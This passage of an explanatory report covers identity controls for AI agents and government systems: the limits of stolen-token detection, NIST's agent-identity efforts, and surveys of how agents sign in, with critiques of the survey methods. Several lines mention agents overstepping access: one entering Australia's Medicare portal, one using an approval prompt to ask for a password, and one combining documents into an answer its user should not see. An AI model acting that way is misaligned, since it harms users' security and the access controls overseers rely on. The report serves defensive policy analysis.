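None of the government breaches described earlier is a documented case of an AI identity check failing to stop a stolen token. The Cyber Safety Review Board, for instance, blamed Microsoft's handling of keys, not a faulty risk score. The argument that these checks can fail this way therefore rests on how the systems work, and it is stronger for some functions than for others.

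If face matching happens only before a token is issued, it cannot stop a thief who steals the token, however good the software is. Whether risk scoring and behaviour analytics can catch the thief depends on how the thief behaves. Many thieves may be careless about where they use a token and how quickly they act, in which case even weak signals would catch them. Hugging Face's AI system for sorting alerts did expose an intruder using valid credentials, but only after most of the activity had taken place.

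An agency could test how well its system detects stolen tokens by having testers use copied tokens on its network without warning the analysts. It would record how many of the copied tokens the system flagged, how long that took, and how many legitimate users it flagged in the same period.

### Rules for agents with accounts

AI agents add a new kind of account holder to these systems. Two NIST groups asked for advice on them in early 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued a general request for information on securing agents, and the NCCoE published the concept paper on identity in February.

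In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a summary for the Technology Policy Institute think tank, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) count more than 80 substantive replies to the general request. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks instead of writing a new one. Many companies wanted each agent to have its own verifiable credentials, narrow permissions and a way to revoke them at machine speed. They saw NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* as a necessary but incomplete basis for agents.

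Several of these companies also proposed their own designs. The identity company Okta wants agents to have "first-class digital identities", while GoDaddy, which sells web addresses, wants to tie agents' names to internet domains. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that whichever design NIST chooses may become the default for everyone and favour the firm that proposed it. They expect even voluntary guidance to end up in federal purchasing rules.

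Anthropic and Microsoft argued that the federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an AI agent that has permission to be in a system and causes harm there. Agencies that follow those definitions might not report such cases, which would make the official counts too low.

Booth and colleagues focus on agents that an organisation runs itself, for office work, security and software development. One of their aims is to link each agent to the person it serves. Suppose the civil servant from the earlier examples has an agent that prepares her briefings. If it signs in with her password, the mail server's log shows only her name. With delegated access, the token names both of them, and the server can allow only actions that both are permitted to take. If she can read and send email but the agent can only read it, a thief who copies the agent's token cannot use it to send messages as her.

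The paper leaves the hardest questions unanswered. Engineers normally give a program only the access rights it needs, but nobody can list these in advance for an agent that chooses its own steps. An agent may also give its user an answer she should not see by combining documents that she is allowed to read individually.

The first stage of Booth and colleagues' project excludes outside agents from untrusted sources. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was of this kind. Agencies also have little control over citizens' own assistants. NIST's *Back to the Future* advises that connecting an assistant securely must also be easy, or people will keep sharing passwords.

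NIST also warns against running an agent on a staff member's computer under that person's account, which lets the agent do anything the person can. The practice weakens behaviour analytics too. If an official opens 60 files a day and her agent opens 2,000, a thief who copies 300 will be hard to notice.

The other habit is to ask a person to approve everything, which leads to the careless approvals that Ganesan feared. NIST compares the result to an attack in which thieves send a user repeated sign-in prompts until the user accepts one. An agent can also use an approval request to ask for a password.

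Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the notice for a talk on 10 November, reports that the concept paper drew over 600 formal responses. The centre has published a summary of the comments but has not yet drafted a description of the demonstration project, according to NCCoE's web page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, so the planned final product, a practical guide with worked examples, is some way off. The page's title uses "SI", for superintelligence, where NIST earlier wrote "AI".

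### Surveys of agents' accounts

The best current figures on how organisations treat AI agents come from *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. In January 2026, 228 IT and security professionals answered online questions, including one about how their agents sign in. They could choose more than one answer.

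| How the agent signs in | Share of respondents | What a thief with its token can do | What stops if staff disable the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application or workload identity | 52% | Whatever that program may do | The program |
| Shared or generic service account | 43% | Whatever any program on the account may do | Every program on the account |
| The agent's own identity | 36% | Whatever that agent may do | The agent |
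| A human user's identity | 31% | Up to everything that person may do | The agent and the person's work |

The last two columns follow from how such accounts work, not from the survey. Another 12% of respondents did not know how their agents signed in.

Baron concludes that most agents borrow an identity, but the question counted organisations, not agents. A firm with one agent on a shared account and 50 with their own identities would count both as a firm that uses shared accounts and as one that gives agents their own identities. Between 43% and 74% of respondents reported at least one agent on a shared account or under a person's identity, depending on how many reported both.

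In the survey, 32% said they could distinguish what agents do from what people do "very clearly". The summary's statement that 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish the two, which is the survey's best-known figure, counts everyone else. The survey also found that 69% agreed at least somewhat that they could trace an agent's actions back to the person or system that started them.

A third of respondents did not know how often their organisation replaced agents' credentials, and 9% said rarely or never. Only 20% replaced them continuously or at each use, the practice closest to the one-hour limit that NIST's draft recommends for access tokens. To cut off a misbehaving agent, 49% would disable its identity and 49% would revoke its session tokens. Staff may hesitate to disable a shared account because doing so also stops the other programs that use it.

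Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write its questions. Nothing suggests that the sample was random, and even if it was, the 43% would have a margin of error of about six points. The respondents came from organisations of many sizes in many places, so the results may not apply to government agencies.

Two other surveys by the Cloud Security Alliance had similar findings and the same weakness, sponsorship by companies that sell identity products. The first, sponsored by Strata Identity, collected 285 responses in autumn 2025. According to CIO Influence, only 18% of respondents were highly confident that their identity systems could manage agents, and 44% used or planned to use fixed API keys for those agents.

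In the other survey, which Token Security sponsored, the Cloud Security Alliance reports that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents in their systems. Respondents can presumably report only the agents that somebody has found, so the figure does not show how many remain undiscovered. An agency cannot review the rights of an agent it does not know about, and it will not know to revoke the agent's token after a theft.
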